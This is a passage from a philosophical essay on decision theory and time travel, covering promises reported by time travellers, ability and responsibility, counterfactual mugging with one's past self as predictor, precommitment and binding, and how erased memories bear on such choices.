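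In the first way of speaking, you can break your promise. You have the $100, you know how to say no, and nobody is threatening you. You can't break it if we include the fact that you pay, but by that standard nobody can ever do anything except what she does, whether or not anyone has seen the future. Lewis supports his view with a second sniper, Tom, who is just like Tim except that he isn't a time traveller and his target is Grandfather's business partner. Tom can obviously kill his target, and Tim has everything Tom has. Likewise, if your neighbour made the same promise to an impostor, she could refuse to pay him, and you are as able to refuse as she is.

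The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin denies that Tim is able, in the ordinary sense, to kill Grandfather. She holds that you are able to do something only if you would, or at least might, succeed if you tried. Tim would fail however he tried, because Grandfather's survival is causally necessary for Tim to do anything.

By Vihvelin's test, though, you probably are able to break the promise, because you don't owe your existence to having paid $100. We have to ask what would have happened if you had tried to refuse. Lewis judges such questions by looking for the most similar possible world in which you do try. That world should avoid large violations of the laws of nature above all, and then match the actual world over as much of space and time as possible, even at the cost of a small violation. If a time traveller had never set out, then nobody would have arrived, since a person appearing from nowhere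 would be a large violation. But a visitor with a false memory of receiving $100 seems to require only a small one, and the whole week before Monday could then stay as it was. So by Lewis's rules, if you had refused, you would have succeeded, and the visitor would have been mistaken. (A causal reasoner who used these rules would also treat the $10,000 as hers whatever she did.)

Wasserman thinks that Lewis's rules go wrong in cases like this. They imply that if Doc Brown had not sent an electron back to 1955, it would have turned up there anyway, so whether something counts as a time traveller depends on its size. A better theory might imply that if you had refused, the visitor would have remembered a refusal and kept his money. But you would still have succeeded in refusing. The answer changes only if the reward keeps you alive. Suppose the $10,000 pays for an operation on Wednesday without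 which you would die. If the gift depends on the payment, then without the payment you would not be alive on Monday to refuse, and you are in much the same position as Tim.

Wasserman sides with Vihvelin about Tim, but he finds it puzzling that nothing seems to hold Tim back. He tentatively suggests that you have an ability only if using it would be compatible with your own causal history. This makes the promise harder to break. Your payment causes the visitor's report, and the report has affected you, so the payment belongs to your causal history even though it lies in your future. You would then be unable to refuse. Yet if the visitor had seen you pay and stayed away, you would have been able to. It is hard to believe that a remark about next Monday could take away an ability without frightening you or changing your mind, which is a reason to doubt that Wasserman's suggestion captures the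 ordinary sense of "able".

### A thousand broken resolutions

The case for inability looks stronger when we imagine many promises. Suppose that visitors truthfully tell a thousand people that they paid, and that all thousand are determined to refuse. They all end up paying anyway. One changes his mind, another hands over the wrong envelope, and a third drops her wallet at the visitor's feet. When every attempt to refuse fails, it can seem that some force must be stopping them.

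Sider's *Time Travel, Coincidences and Counterfactuals* (2002) answers this worry for a case in which an institute sends assassins back to kill their own infant selves and every one of them fails. He compares the assassins to "permanent bachelors", people who never marry. Some permanent bachelors don't want to marry, some never find a partner, and some slip on a banana peel on the way to the altar and die. No force keeps them single. If any of them had married, he wouldn't have counted as a permanent bachelor. Similarly, by considering only people who are truthfully told that they paid, we have left out everyone who would have refused. The thousand accidents are extraordinary, but they follow from how we defined the group.

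Sider also argues that Vihvelin's test is reliable only if we don't hold fixed what happens after the attempt. Otherwise the test implies that no permanent bachelor is able to marry, because his attempt fails in every world where he remains a permanent bachelor. So we shouldn't hold fixed that the visitor's report is true, since its truth depends on what you do on Monday. We can hold fixed the visitor's words, which you have already heard, and imagine that a mistaken man spoke them. In that world you try to refuse and succeed. Sider's more basic objection is that the test works in everyday life because repeated failure usually indicates an obstacle, such as a weak arm or a locked door. A run of unconnected accidents doesn't indicate one, even if we know in advance that some accident will happen.

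Critics of Lewis have found it unsatisfying to explain Tim's failures by accidents alone. *The End of Mystery* argues that Lewis and his critics are explaining different things. It compares Tim to a walker who tries to cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. One afternoon she fails because she loses concentration and doubles back, but she fails every time because no such route exists, as Euler proved. Similarly, a jammed gun explains why Tim fails on one occasion, while the impossibility of a contradiction explains why he must fail every time.

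The same distinction applies to the thousand promises. You may pay because you dropped your wallet, but everyone in the group pays because a report of a payment can be true only if the payment happens. This logical requirement explains the pattern without forcing anyone to pay. Unlike the walker, each person in the group could have done what she was trying to do, and the visitor would then have reported something different.

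### Credit and blame

If you do pay, you might ask whether you deserve any credit, given that the visitor's story ruled out anything else. Wasserman connects responsibility with ability. You could hold him responsible for breaking a promise to walk across the room, but it would make no sense to blame him for breaking a promise to walk across the ocean. On this view, a person who is correctly told that she will break her promise might plead that she had no other option.

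Many philosophers think that we can be responsible even when we couldn't have done otherwise. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential theory, responsibility depends on whether you acted from a decision process that responds to reasons. In *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, Cyr and Tognazzini (2024) defend this theory against an objection from Yishai Cohen. In Cohen's story, people can kill by willing a death, and victims can save themselves by willing the attempt to fail. Zoe travels back and tries to kill her younger self, who saves herself. There is no possible world in which young Zoe lets her older self kill her, so it seems that her decision couldn't have responded to any reason to let herself be killed. But if the attacker were someone unrelated, young Zoe would count as responsive to reasons, although nothing about her had changed.

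Cyr and Tognazzini reply that Cohen considers what young Zoe could have done, whereas the theory concerns her way of deciding. The same way of deciding might lead someone to sacrifice herself to an enemy soldier for the sake of her community. According to Fischer and Ravizza, if a way of deciding can lead someone to act on one reason to do otherwise, it can lead her to act on any such reason she recognises, so a single example is enough.

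If Cyr and Tognazzini are right, you can deserve credit for paying the visitor because your way of deciding responds to reasons. For example, you might have kept the $100 if your child had needed medicine. For the same reason, you would deserve blame for refusing, and you couldn't excuse yourself by saying that he had already seen you do it. If he gets the $100 only because your wallet fell open at his feet, you deserve no credit, since you didn't decide to pay. Arguably you haven't kept your promise either.

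### Whether there is any point in trying

Being able to refuse doesn't give you a reason to try. Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss a case from Nikk Effingham in which a man plans to travel to 1930 and kill his grandfather, and a bookmaker offers odds of ten million to one on his success. You would be foolish to bet on him, even if he is a good shot. If you are certain that the visitor's report is true, betting that you will refuse would be equally foolish.

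Trying to refuse can leave you worse off, because whether the report is true depends partly on whether you try. If the visitor rewards payment, someone who is determined to refuse and fails only once in 10,000 times will be rewarded only that often. Her average gain is about $1, while someone who pays willingly gains $9,900. The argument that you have nothing to lose by trying, since you will pay anyway if the report is true and save $100 if it is false, overlooks this dependence. Once the money is in your hand, the decision theories differ as they did over the visitor who pays first.

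Trying to break the promise also affects how you come to pay. If you go to the door willing to keep it, you lose $100. If you are determined to break it and the report is true, something has to thwart you, and you may lose more than $100.

Your promise gives you a further reason to pay, which Nesov's agent doesn't have. It is an odd promise, because the visitor gave you the money after he had already seen you pay, so he never had to rely on your word. But he has done his part and you agreed to do yours, and most people would think that is enough for the promise to count.

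A cleverer plan is to use the report to bring about something you want. Effingham describes a case in which you can trick an enemy into trying to use a time machine. You are certain that only a virus could stop him from activating it, and the virus has a minuscule chance of killing him first. Effingham argues that most kinds of time travel are metaphysically impossible, and concludes that if you tricked your enemy, the virus would kill him. Your trick doesn't physically affect the virus, but Effingham thinks this kind of dependence is causation, or should count as a substitute for it when you decide what to do.

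You could try the same thing with a lottery ticket by resolving to pay the visitor only if your ticket wins. If he then said that you paid, a win would become more likely, but you would still probably lose. Suppose the ticket has one chance in ten million, and the impostor and the accident have the same chances as before. If we discard contradictions and rescale the remaining probabilities, your chance of winning rises to about one in 100,000. It is still about 1,000 times likelier that an accident will make you pay, and about 100,000 times likelier that the visitor is an impostor.

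### Faking the payment

You might be able to keep the $100 without contradicting anything the visitor saw. Suppose you give his younger self counterfeit bills. He believes you have paid, travels back, and sincerely tells you that you kept your promise. His report is false, but the history is consistent. So even a person who always breaks such promises can hear a sincere but false report that she kept one.

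Effingham thinks it can be rational to arrange evidence in this way even when the stakes are terrible. In one of his cases, his future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and says that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change history, but the message might be wrong. You could use torture or hypnosis to convince the present Effingham that a war has happened, poison him with polonium, and send him back to deliver the message. Everyone else would then survive, and Effingham thinks you should do it.

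In another case, which Effingham takes from Daniel Nolan, you have travelled back to an archaeological dig where you may keep whatever you find. A newspaper from the future, which is probably accurate, reports that a person with one thumb will find a statue that you want more than your thumb. Everyone there seems to have both thumbs, and you have hedge clippers. Effingham thinks you should cut off your thumb.

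Lewis accused evidential decision theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", and cutting off your thumb looks like an example. Effingham disagrees, because he thinks that in time-travel cases the good outcome can depend causally on your act, so a causal reasoner should do what an evidential one does.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that this doesn't follow. Even if a one-thumbed person finds the statue, losing a thumb doesn't help you dig, and the finder might be someone else with one thumb. We could rule that out by holding fixed that everyone else has two thumbs. But then we have in effect held fixed that you find the statue, and you may as well keep digging and regret that you will somehow lose a thumb along the way. They think the same reply works for the war.

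Their reply is persuasive about the thumb, but it doesn't apply to the forged notes. The newspaper doesn't cause anyone to find the statue, whereas the visitor's belief that you paid causes him to reward you. If you deceive him into believing it, you cause him to give you the $10,000. A causal reasoner who accepts that her acts can affect the past therefore has a reason to consider fraud that doesn't depend on any special principle about time travel.

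Whether the fraud is profitable depends on how likely he is to notice. Suppose the forgery costs $20 and he detects it before he travels with probability d, in which case he gives you nothing. Planning to forge is then worth (1 − d) × $10,000 − $20, and planning to pay is worth $9,900. Forging saves you $80 but risks the $10,000, so it is better only if d is below 0.8%.

If you are going to forge the notes, the visitor's report that you kept your promise means that he didn't notice, so this risk has gone. But if you are going to pay him properly, his report shows only that he accepted real money, not that he would have accepted forgeries. Whether you can deceive him depends on exactly what he saw. If he only glanced at an envelope, almost anything could have been inside. If he took the notes to a bank and the cashier examined each one, you will probably have to give him $100.

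## When the predictor is your past self

Your past self can take Omega's place as the predictor in counterfactual mugging, without any time travel or simulation. Someone could ask her on Sunday what you will do on Monday, then reward you according to her answer. She would know you better than most predictors could.

### The roles of an earlier self

An earlier self can forecast what you will do, promise that you will do it, or benefit because you will. One person often does all three, as Parfit's hitchhiker does when she tells the driver that she will pay in the city. If you, her later self, refuse to pay, her forecast was wrong and you have broken her promise, but she keeps whatever she has already received.

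Here is a case constructed to isolate the forecaster. On Sunday a stranger explains that he will toss a coin on Monday. On tails he will ask you for $100, and you may refuse. On heads he will give you $200 if, on Sunday, you sincerely forecast that you would pay on tails. He can detect insincerity but has no other way of predicting you. Suppose that your forecasts about yourself are right 70% of the time, whether you would pay or refuse. Before the toss, the two policies are worth

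Paying: 0.5 × 0.7 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $20

Refusing: 0.5 × 0.3 × $200 = $30

Under the accuracy formula for outside predictors, the threshold for these stakes is 75%, so even an updateless reasoner refuses at 70% accuracy. If your forecasts were right 80% of the time, paying would be worth $30 and refusing $20.

The result changes if your prediction errors all go in the same direction. Suppose you always sincerely expect to pay, even if you would refuse. You then collect $200 on heads whatever your policy is, so refusing has a higher expected value ($100) than paying ($50).

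It also matters whether the earlier self knew about the deal. Sunday's self heard the rules and could have agreed to them, but the earlier self of Nesov's agent had never heard of Omega, so she agreed to nothing. People who think Nesov's agent should pay often appeal to an idealised earlier self who would have agreed if she had known the rules. An actual agreement is part of your history and might bind you as a promise does. It is harder to see how a hypothetical agreement, used to work out which policy is best, could bind anyone.

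### Forecasting yourself and committing yourself

Your past self forecasts your choice with much the same reasoning you will use to make it, whereas an outside predictor can study that reasoning without finding it persuasive. If your past self is convinced on Sunday by the case for refusing to pay, she will expect it to convince you on Monday, so she can't sincerely forecast that you will pay. If a better argument changes her mind, it will probably change both the forecast and the choice.

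Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, base an argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem on this kind of continuity. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through after the ball is hit. They argue that a rational person's mental states cohere over time, so her choice and the prediction have a common cause, and the standard argument for taking both boxes is mistaken. A causal reasoner can accept the common cause and still take both boxes, since she thinks her choice can't change that cause, just as giving up smoking can't remove a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. But the argument has some force when the predictor is your past self. If you forecast on Sunday that you would pay on tails, and meant to, then refusing on tails seems to be a failure by your own standards, even though it saves you $100.

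Your past self can also make her forecast come true. Suppose she signs a contract on Sunday under which you lose $150 if you refuse to pay on tails. You will then pay, and she can sincerely say so. The plan is worth

0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50,

which is $20 more than refusing was worth with a 70% forecast. She should therefore be willing to spend up to $20 on the contract, although without it she should plan to refuse.

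The LessWrong post *Pre-commitment* distinguishes between earning the reward, which requires that the predictor can detect your precommitment, and being bound by it, which requires that you follow through. A private resolution that Omega can't detect might bind you but earn nothing. When the predictor is your past self, she can detect any sincere resolution she makes because she knows what she has resolved to do.

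It isn't obvious that you should treat your own future choices as things to forecast. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (White 2020) describes someone wondering whether to call her mother on Mother's Day. It would be nice to call, but only if she will be kind, and their past conversations suggest that she won't be. It seems prudent for her to plan around her own failings. Yet it is odd for her to cite her future unkindness as a reason not to call, because being kind is up to her.

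A theory that leaves out the forecast can lead to bad choices. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) considers an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best plan is to go and not drink, so a theory on which she should follow the best plan implies that she should go. Meacham counts this against such theories. Similarly, on Sunday you shouldn't rely on a plan to pay if you have good reason to think you won't carry it out.

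### Doing what you would have precommitted to

Contracts need advance notice, which Nesov's agent didn't have. The LessWrong user MBlume proposed a rule that works without it. Under this rule, you should take any action your past self would have precommitted to if it had had perfect knowledge and your current preferences.

"Perfect knowledge" can't be literal here. A past self who knew everything would know that the coin was going to land tails, and she would precommit to keeping the $100. Paying follows from the rule only if she knows how the game works and how reliable the predictor is, but not how the coin lands.

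Another LessWrong user accepted only half of the argument for the rule. Let p be the chance that Omega ever appears and q the chance that you would pay. Before the toss, your willingness to pay is worth p × q × $4,950, so you should make q as close to 1 as you can. Once the coin has landed tails, you no longer count the possible futures that contained the reward, so you prefer to keep the money. He concluded that a rational agent can want to bind herself to paying, yet refuse to pay if she hasn't managed to do so. He thought he would probably refuse.

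He then looked for ways to bind himself. You could give an intermediary access to your bank account and tell him to pay Omega whatever you say, so that you no longer have a choice. Or you could deposit $1,000 with someone who will return it only if you pay, which leaves you the choice but gives you a reason to pay. Both arrangements take time or money, and Omega will almost certainly never appear. If the chance is one in a billion, being certain to pay is worth about 0.0005 cents. He settled on a cheaper method and publicly pledged one beer to every member of LessWrong if he ever failed to pay.

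In the comments, another user suggested relying on self-respect. If you would feel worse about breaking your word to yourself than about losing $100, you have a penalty that is free to set up. But the penalty is only as large as the value you place on your integrity, and he doubted it would be enough in the version where Omega asks for murders.

Whether you gain by binding yourself in advance for situations you have never heard of also depends on which predictors exist. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this version, but those committed to one box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks we have no more reason to expect the original demon than this one. A reader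 replied that people often reward those they expect to be trustworthy and rarely reward those they expect to take advantage. This is a good reason to be reliable towards other people, but it gives less support to paying Nesov's Omega, because someone who refuses to pay can still keep all her promises to others.

### Commitment theory

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied accepts that refusing may be the rational choice but recommends paying anyway. Schmied asks readers to make a "great commitment" to always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how we should make our future selves depart from them. Schmied thinks this gives the same practical advice as functional decision theory, without claiming that paying is rational or that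 your choice affects the past.

His first example is blackmail. Omega knows an embarrassing secret and threatens to publish it unless you pay him $100. Making the threat leaves him slightly worse off, so he makes it only if he predicts that you will pay. If you are committed to refusing, he will almost certainly leave you alone. If you do receive the threat, you may find that $100 is a low price for keeping the secret, but the great commitment still requires you to refuse.

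The Bomb case, which Schmied adapts from Will MacAskill, is much harder to accept. You are the last person alive, and you must open one of two transparent boxes. The right box will shower your living room with glitter that takes hours to clean up. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. Omega, long dead, put the bomb there if and only if he predicted that you would choose the right box on seeing a bomb in the left. He erred only once in a trillion trillion cases.

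If your policy is to choose the right box when you see the bomb, you will almost certainly have to clean up. If you would choose the left box even then, Omega will almost certainly have left it empty, and you can open it safely. If cleaning up is as bad as losing $100, the second policy is better when judged in advance, unless burning to death is worse than losing 10^26 dollars. Functional decision theory and the great commitment therefore both recommend opening the box with the bomb in it.

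Schmied tells the story from the point of view of a man who keeps the commitment. The man weeps, curses Omega, reaches for the other box and finds that he can't betray his past self. A person dying out of loyalty is easier to imagine than one dying because he believes it is the best way to avoid glitter. But loyalty doesn't show that the man ought to die, and the past self he is protecting would have been horrified to see the bomb. Schmied leaves open whether anyone could keep the commitment at such stakes. He also says that he doesn't hold the theory, because he thinks any full defence of these choices must address which possible situations are real.

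In the comments under *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He argued that we shouldn't accept that we ought to make our future selves irrational before ruling out a simpler account on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that one could instead speak of two facets of rationality. The dispute is more than verbal, because someone facing the bomb still has to open one of the boxes, and the new terminology doesn't settle which facet she should follow if the two conflict.

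### Binding and resolute choice

Philosophers discussed the same problem earlier under the name "binding". Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) defend standard decision theory in cases where it leads people to disaster. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he gets through them all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking the present one makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends with −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces, she would stay in Eden with nearly the whole apple.

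Arntzenius and his co-authors do not fault Eve's reasoning. Meacham quotes them as saying that some situations "exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". The same defence would apply to a causal reasoner who meets Parfit's driver in the desert. On this view she is rational, but would be better off if she could bind herself to pay.

Meacham points out that binding can mean either taking an extra option, like the contract on Sunday, that settles now what will happen later, or having the willpower to form a plan and carry it out. Arntzenius and his co-authors need the extra option. Willpower alone wouldn't help someone who always follows standard decision theory, because the theory requires her to refuse at the moment of payment, so paying would mean no longer following it.

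Meacham's main objection is that adding an option changes the problem. If Eve could bind herself, she would be fine, but she would be in a different situation. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) gives a parallel. A hitchhiker with enough charm could persuade the driver to rescue him whether or not he was going to pay. When the driver leaves a less charming hitchhiker behind, she does so because he won't pay later, and nobody concludes that she is punishing him for lacking charm.

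Schwarz has more sympathy for Arntzenius and his co-authors, and he is open to the idea that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind herself. This would explain how such an agent could pay, but it doesn't help Nesov's agent, who is not bound and still has to choose whether to pay.

In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990), an agent chooses the best plan and later follows it because she resolved to, without needing a contract or penalty. If she resolved on Sunday to pay on tails, she pays on Monday if the coin lands tails. But Greene notes that this helps only people who had warning. Someone who first hears of the game after the toss has made no resolution, so McClennen's theory recommends the same choice to her as the standard theory. Greene thinks any theory that requires an actual commitment will fail in the same way.

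Greene's own theory removes this requirement. On standard theories, you judge an option by how good it looks when you choose, and Greene thinks this makes people predictably less successful. He proposes "inceptive maximization", on which you should follow the plan that would have had the highest expected value at the beginning, even if you hadn't made the plan or didn't exist then. You judge the plan by your present values and by what it would have caused, so Greene's agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem but still smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

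A natural objection is that the past is over, and a decision now should depend on how things stand now. Greene answers that a theory of rationality should help people achieve their aims, and that agents who follow his theory can expect to do better. This is persuasive for the hitchhiker, who is alive because of the kind of person he is. It is weaker for someone who has seen tails, because her plan did better only on average and she already knows she has lost.

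### Which earlier self counts

Different earlier selves can give different advice. Greene starts from a proposal by David Gauthier, which says that you should do something if it was part of the best plan at some earlier time. He shows that this isn't specific enough with a case involving two predictions. A first psychologist gives you $1 billion if she predicts that you will accept $1,000 later. After that, a second psychologist gives you $1 million if he predicts that you will refuse it. Each is right 90% of the time. Before either prediction, the plans are worth

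Accepting: 0.9 × $1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $900,101,000

Refusing: 0.1 × $1,000,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $100,900,000

Between the two psychologists' predictions, whether you get the billion is already settled. Accepting then adds $101,000 on average and refusing adds $900,000. So at that point you would bind yourself to refuse, but before either prediction you would bind yourself to accept. Greene sides with the earlier self because that self takes both predictions into account. He extends the argument back to the beginning of everything, since it would be arbitrary for a prediction to matter if it came just after your birth but not just before.

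Such an early standpoint is hard to describe. Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, you should do what you would have committed to doing given your initial beliefs, and he considers several meanings of "initial". The first beliefs you actually had seem an arbitrary choice. The beliefs you ought to have with no evidence are less arbitrary, but Greene objects that someone with no evidence wouldn't know what day it was. If she thought there was less than a 0.1% chance that the driver's prediction was still to come, she would think it a bad plan to pay $1,000 for a life worth $1,000,000.

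Moving back in time also doesn't help when the result was always fixed, as with a deterministic coin or a digit of pi. The important factor in these versions is what the earlier self knows, and the date is only a rough guide to that.

One answer, from the thread under Schmied's post, is to go back only as far as necessary and imagine making the commitment before any experience indicated that you would face this problem. This works for the hitchhiker and for Nesov's agent, and it doesn't require you to forget what you value or what kind of universe you live in. Greene's case of the two psychologists is still difficult, because you might have been equally ignorant of the problem before the first prediction and between the first and second.

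A reader of Schmied's post raised a related limit on real commitments. The great commitment would make you disregard only what you learn after making it, because committing to disregard what you already knew would look worse to you when you made the commitment. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for people, since nobody has predicted people's earlier selves accurately enough. A past self who forecasts your behaviour may be an exception. If she made her forecast on Sunday and you made the great commitment on Monday morning, the commitment came too late to influence her forecast.

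Even an earlier self who knows all the rules can choose a bad plan. In a case from Schwarz, a door on the left leads to a box containing $7. A door on the right leads to a black box and a white one, and a psychologist has put $10 in whichever one she thinks you would take. Suppose you have no idea which one that is. If you hold the contents fixed, a plan to go right and take the black box is worth $5, and so is a plan to take the white one. The plan to go left seems best at $7. But going right is worth $10 if the psychologist is reliable, because you will take the box she expected. Following the plan your past self ranked highest is therefore good advice only if that self evaluated the plans in the right way.

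### Releasing yourself from a promise

The person you make a promise to can usually release you from it, so if you made the promise to yourself, you seem able to release yourself whenever you like. Your earlier self reasons as you do, so whatever persuaded you to break the promise would have persuaded her too. If she had seen the coin land tails, she would have wanted to keep the $100.

This makes promises to oneself look too easy to escape. Suppose you promise yourself that you will go to the gym tomorrow, but then you feel lazy. Laziness doesn't excuse you, even if your past self would have let you off had she felt as lazy, because she made the promise to get you to go anyway. If the gym is on fire, you have a real excuse. A reasonable test is whether your past self would have accepted the excuse when she made the promise. In the counterfactual mugging, your Sunday self would have accepted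 a medical emergency as an excuse for not paying, but not the coin landing tails, because that was the only case in which she promised to pay.

The refuser can answer that this test favours your Sunday self's opinion for no good reason. When a friend no longer needs your help, she releases you from your promise to give it, even if she would have insisted on it last week. Likewise, your Sunday self has nothing to gain from your payment once the coin has landed tails. The refuser seems right if your Sunday self is the only person you promised. If you also promised the stranger with the coin, only he can release you from that promise. But then your reason to pay is an ordinary promise to somebody else, which Nesov's agent never made.

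The philosopher Johanna Thoma doubts that deals with yourself can bind you. She imagines going to a conference in a beautiful city on the understanding that she will work in the evenings, but once there, she would rather enjoy the city. If her past self was a different person, that person never consulted her, so she owes them nothing, just as you would owe nothing to a neighbour who harvested your field while you slept. If her past self was the same person, she has changed her mind and is free to revise her plan.

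Her second point applies less well to the mugging. The traveller at the conference now wants something different, whereas the person who has seen tails still wants money just as she did before, and only her information has changed. The first point applies even more strongly to the mugging than to the conference, because the neighbour at least harvested the field. On tails, you have gained nothing from your earlier self's plan and are asked for $100.

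### New evidence and new values

Monday's self knows everything that Sunday's self knew, and also how the coin landed, so it can seem perverse to let Sunday's self decide. The defender of paying can reply that a good plan already covers new evidence. "Pay on tails if the predictor is reliable, and otherwise refuse" is a better plan than "always pay", because you keep your money if you discover that the predictor guesses at random. When you discover that the coin landed tails, you learn only which part of the plan applies, and under that part you pay a reliable predictor.

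Meacham answers a similar complaint, that it isn't reasonable to act on your initial beliefs when you have better ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends given your current beliefs, then anyone who makes the complaint is already assuming that the standard theory is correct. He thinks we should choose between theories by how plausible their advice is in particular cases. By that test, the hitchhiker case supports planning ahead, but the Bomb case counts heavily against it.

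However, no rule discussed here requires you to pay if you learn something that the plan did not allow for, such as that the stranger's coin has two tails or that his $200 was never real. Sunday's calculation was about a different game, and an earlier self who had considered the possibility would have made an exception for it.

A change of values is harder to deal with. Meacham mentions someone who cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but will later care only about money. If she must follow the plans that her earlier values favoured, she will spend the rest of her life promoting happiness that she no longer cares about. MBlume's rule and Greene's theory avoid this by combining the earlier self's position before the prediction with your current preferences.

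But the refuser can say that since seeing tails she no longer cares at all about what would have happened on heads. Given those preferences, the reward is worthless from any standpoint, and a plan to pay loses $100 whenever it has an effect. She should then refuse under a rule that uses current preferences. To show that she should pay, the defender has to insist on the preferences she had before the toss, or argue that learning how a coin landed shouldn't change what she cares about. The second answer is better because insisting on old preferences would also mean condemning the reformed miser and anyone else who has changed for good reasons.

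### Debts to the past and present endorsement

In *Choosing for changing selves I*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of selves who take turns making its decisions. On his view, the present self should consider the values of future selves, though it may give its own more weight. He also holds that we can have obligations to past selves. If we now benefit from sacrifices they made, we should give their values some weight too.

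A benefit from your past self is a more plausible source of obligation than a promise to yourself, because you can't cancel a benefit you have already received. It suits cases where the reward comes before the payment. Suppose your earlier self gave up a holiday to earn a visitor's trust, and you are living on the $10,000 he paid in advance. You then have some reason to respect her wish that you pay the visitor.

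In the mugging, the principle doesn't support paying. Your earlier self's policy benefits you only on heads, and the stranger asks you for $100 only on tails, when you have no benefit to repay. A payer could reply that you owe your past selves for much more than this bet, such as your education and savings, and that they would have wanted you to be someone who keeps to good policies. That may give their wishes some weight, but it doesn't mean you have to obey them, and they also wanted you to have the $100.

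A payer can instead deny that she owes her past self anything, and pay because she now believes that choosing by the best policy is right. Thinking about an earlier self is then only a way to compare the policies without being influenced by the result of the toss. Her reason doesn't depend on a promise, so there is nothing to release her from, and it doesn't matter that Nesov's agent never agreed to the game. This leaves the original disagreement about whether a policy's average payoff should guide someone who knows that the coin landed tails, which loyalty to a past self no longer helps to settle.

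A payer is also easier to forecast if she still endorses the policy when she pays. If Sunday's self expects to pay only because she will feel bound by her word, she might talk herself out of it by Monday. She is less likely to do so if she expects to find the policy as convincing after the toss as before it. Suppose this raises the accuracy of her forecasts from 70% to 95%. At 70%, she did better to refuse. At 95%, paying is worth $45 before the toss and refusing is worth $5, so she does better to pay.

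## What memories show, and how they bear on the choice

An earlier self leaves you her memories as well as her plans. People who pay because paying is the best policy can ignore how the coin landed, but everyone else needs to know. You usually know how a past toss came out because you remember it, so if someone may have tampered with your memory, you can't be sure that you lost the toss.

### A visit you may have forgotten

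The following invented case shows how much this matters. Last year someone tossed a fair coin. If it landed tails, nothing happened. If it landed heads, a visitor from next week came to see you and put $10,000 in an account that you can't yet inspect, provided that he had seen you pay $100 today. History is fixed, and the visitor makes no mistakes. A collector now explains all this and asks you for $100, as she would have done however the coin landed. You don't remember any visitor, but if the coin landed heads, there was a probability m that he would erase your memory of his visit.

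You could have no such memory because the coin landed tails, which had a probability of 1/2, or because it landed heads and the visitor erased your memory, which had a probability of m/2. The chance of heads is therefore

(m/2) / (1/2 + m/2) = m/(1 + m).

Suppose you update on what you remember and treat the reward as depending on the payment. (An evidential reasoner treats the reward this way while the account is sealed, and a causal reasoner does if she lets the past vary with what the visitor saw.) You then pay when the chance of heads times $10,000 exceeds $100, so the chance must be above 1%, which requires m to be above 1/99. The last two columns below give the value of two policies before the toss.

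| m | Chance of heads | Value of paying now | Policy: always pay | Policy: pay only if you remember a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −$100 | $4,900 | $4,950 |
| 1/99 | 1/100 | $0 | $4,900 | $4,900 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | $3,233 | $4,900 | $2,475 |
| 1 | 1/2 | $4,900 | $4,900 | $0 |

If your memory is perfect, you are as certain of tails as Nesov's agent. Paying then loses you $100, although before the toss always paying had an expected value of $4,900 and never paying had an expected value of zero. If the visitor erases memories of heads half the time, you are buying a one-in-three chance of $10,000 for $100, which is an ordinary bet that you can accept without updateless decision theory. Doubting your memory has the same effect as suspecting that you are a simulation.

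However, as the last column shows, the conflict that perfect memory restores is milder than Nesov's. With perfect memory, the best policy is to pay only if you remember a visit, so an updateless reasoner who remembers none also keeps her $100. The two policies are equally good when m is 1/99, so in this game people who update and people who don't agree at every value of m. They disagree only if the reward goes to people who would pay while remembering no visit. A visitor who has erased your memory can see whether you would. If he never erases memories, nobody on heads is in that position, and he has to model you as Omega does.

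m is the chance that you would have forgotten the time traveller if he had come. The rules of the game can set it at any level, even though most people would put the chance that they have actually forgotten a time traveller at far below 1%. m also has to account for every other trace of the visit. Suppose you keep a diary, and the visitor destroys the entry only half of the times that he erases your memory. Finding nothing in the diary then halves m, which lowers your chance of heads from 1/3 to 1/5.

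### The road to Shangri-La

The formula assumes that what you should believe about the coin depends on the evidence you have now. In 2003, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius published a case that tests this assumption. By law, travellers must not know which path they took to Shangri-La once they are inside. A fair coin toss determines whether you go by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians replace your memories of the journey with memories of the mountains as you enter, but they leave your memory alone if you go by the mountains.

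Suppose you go by the mountains. On the way you are certain of this, since you can see them. Once inside, you know that you would remember mountains either way, and Arntzenius argues that your confidence should fall back to 1/2, even though nobody has touched your memory and you have learned nothing unexpected. The formula gives the same answer for m = 1, so someone who spent last year without a visitor, and knew it at the time, should now give tails only an even chance.

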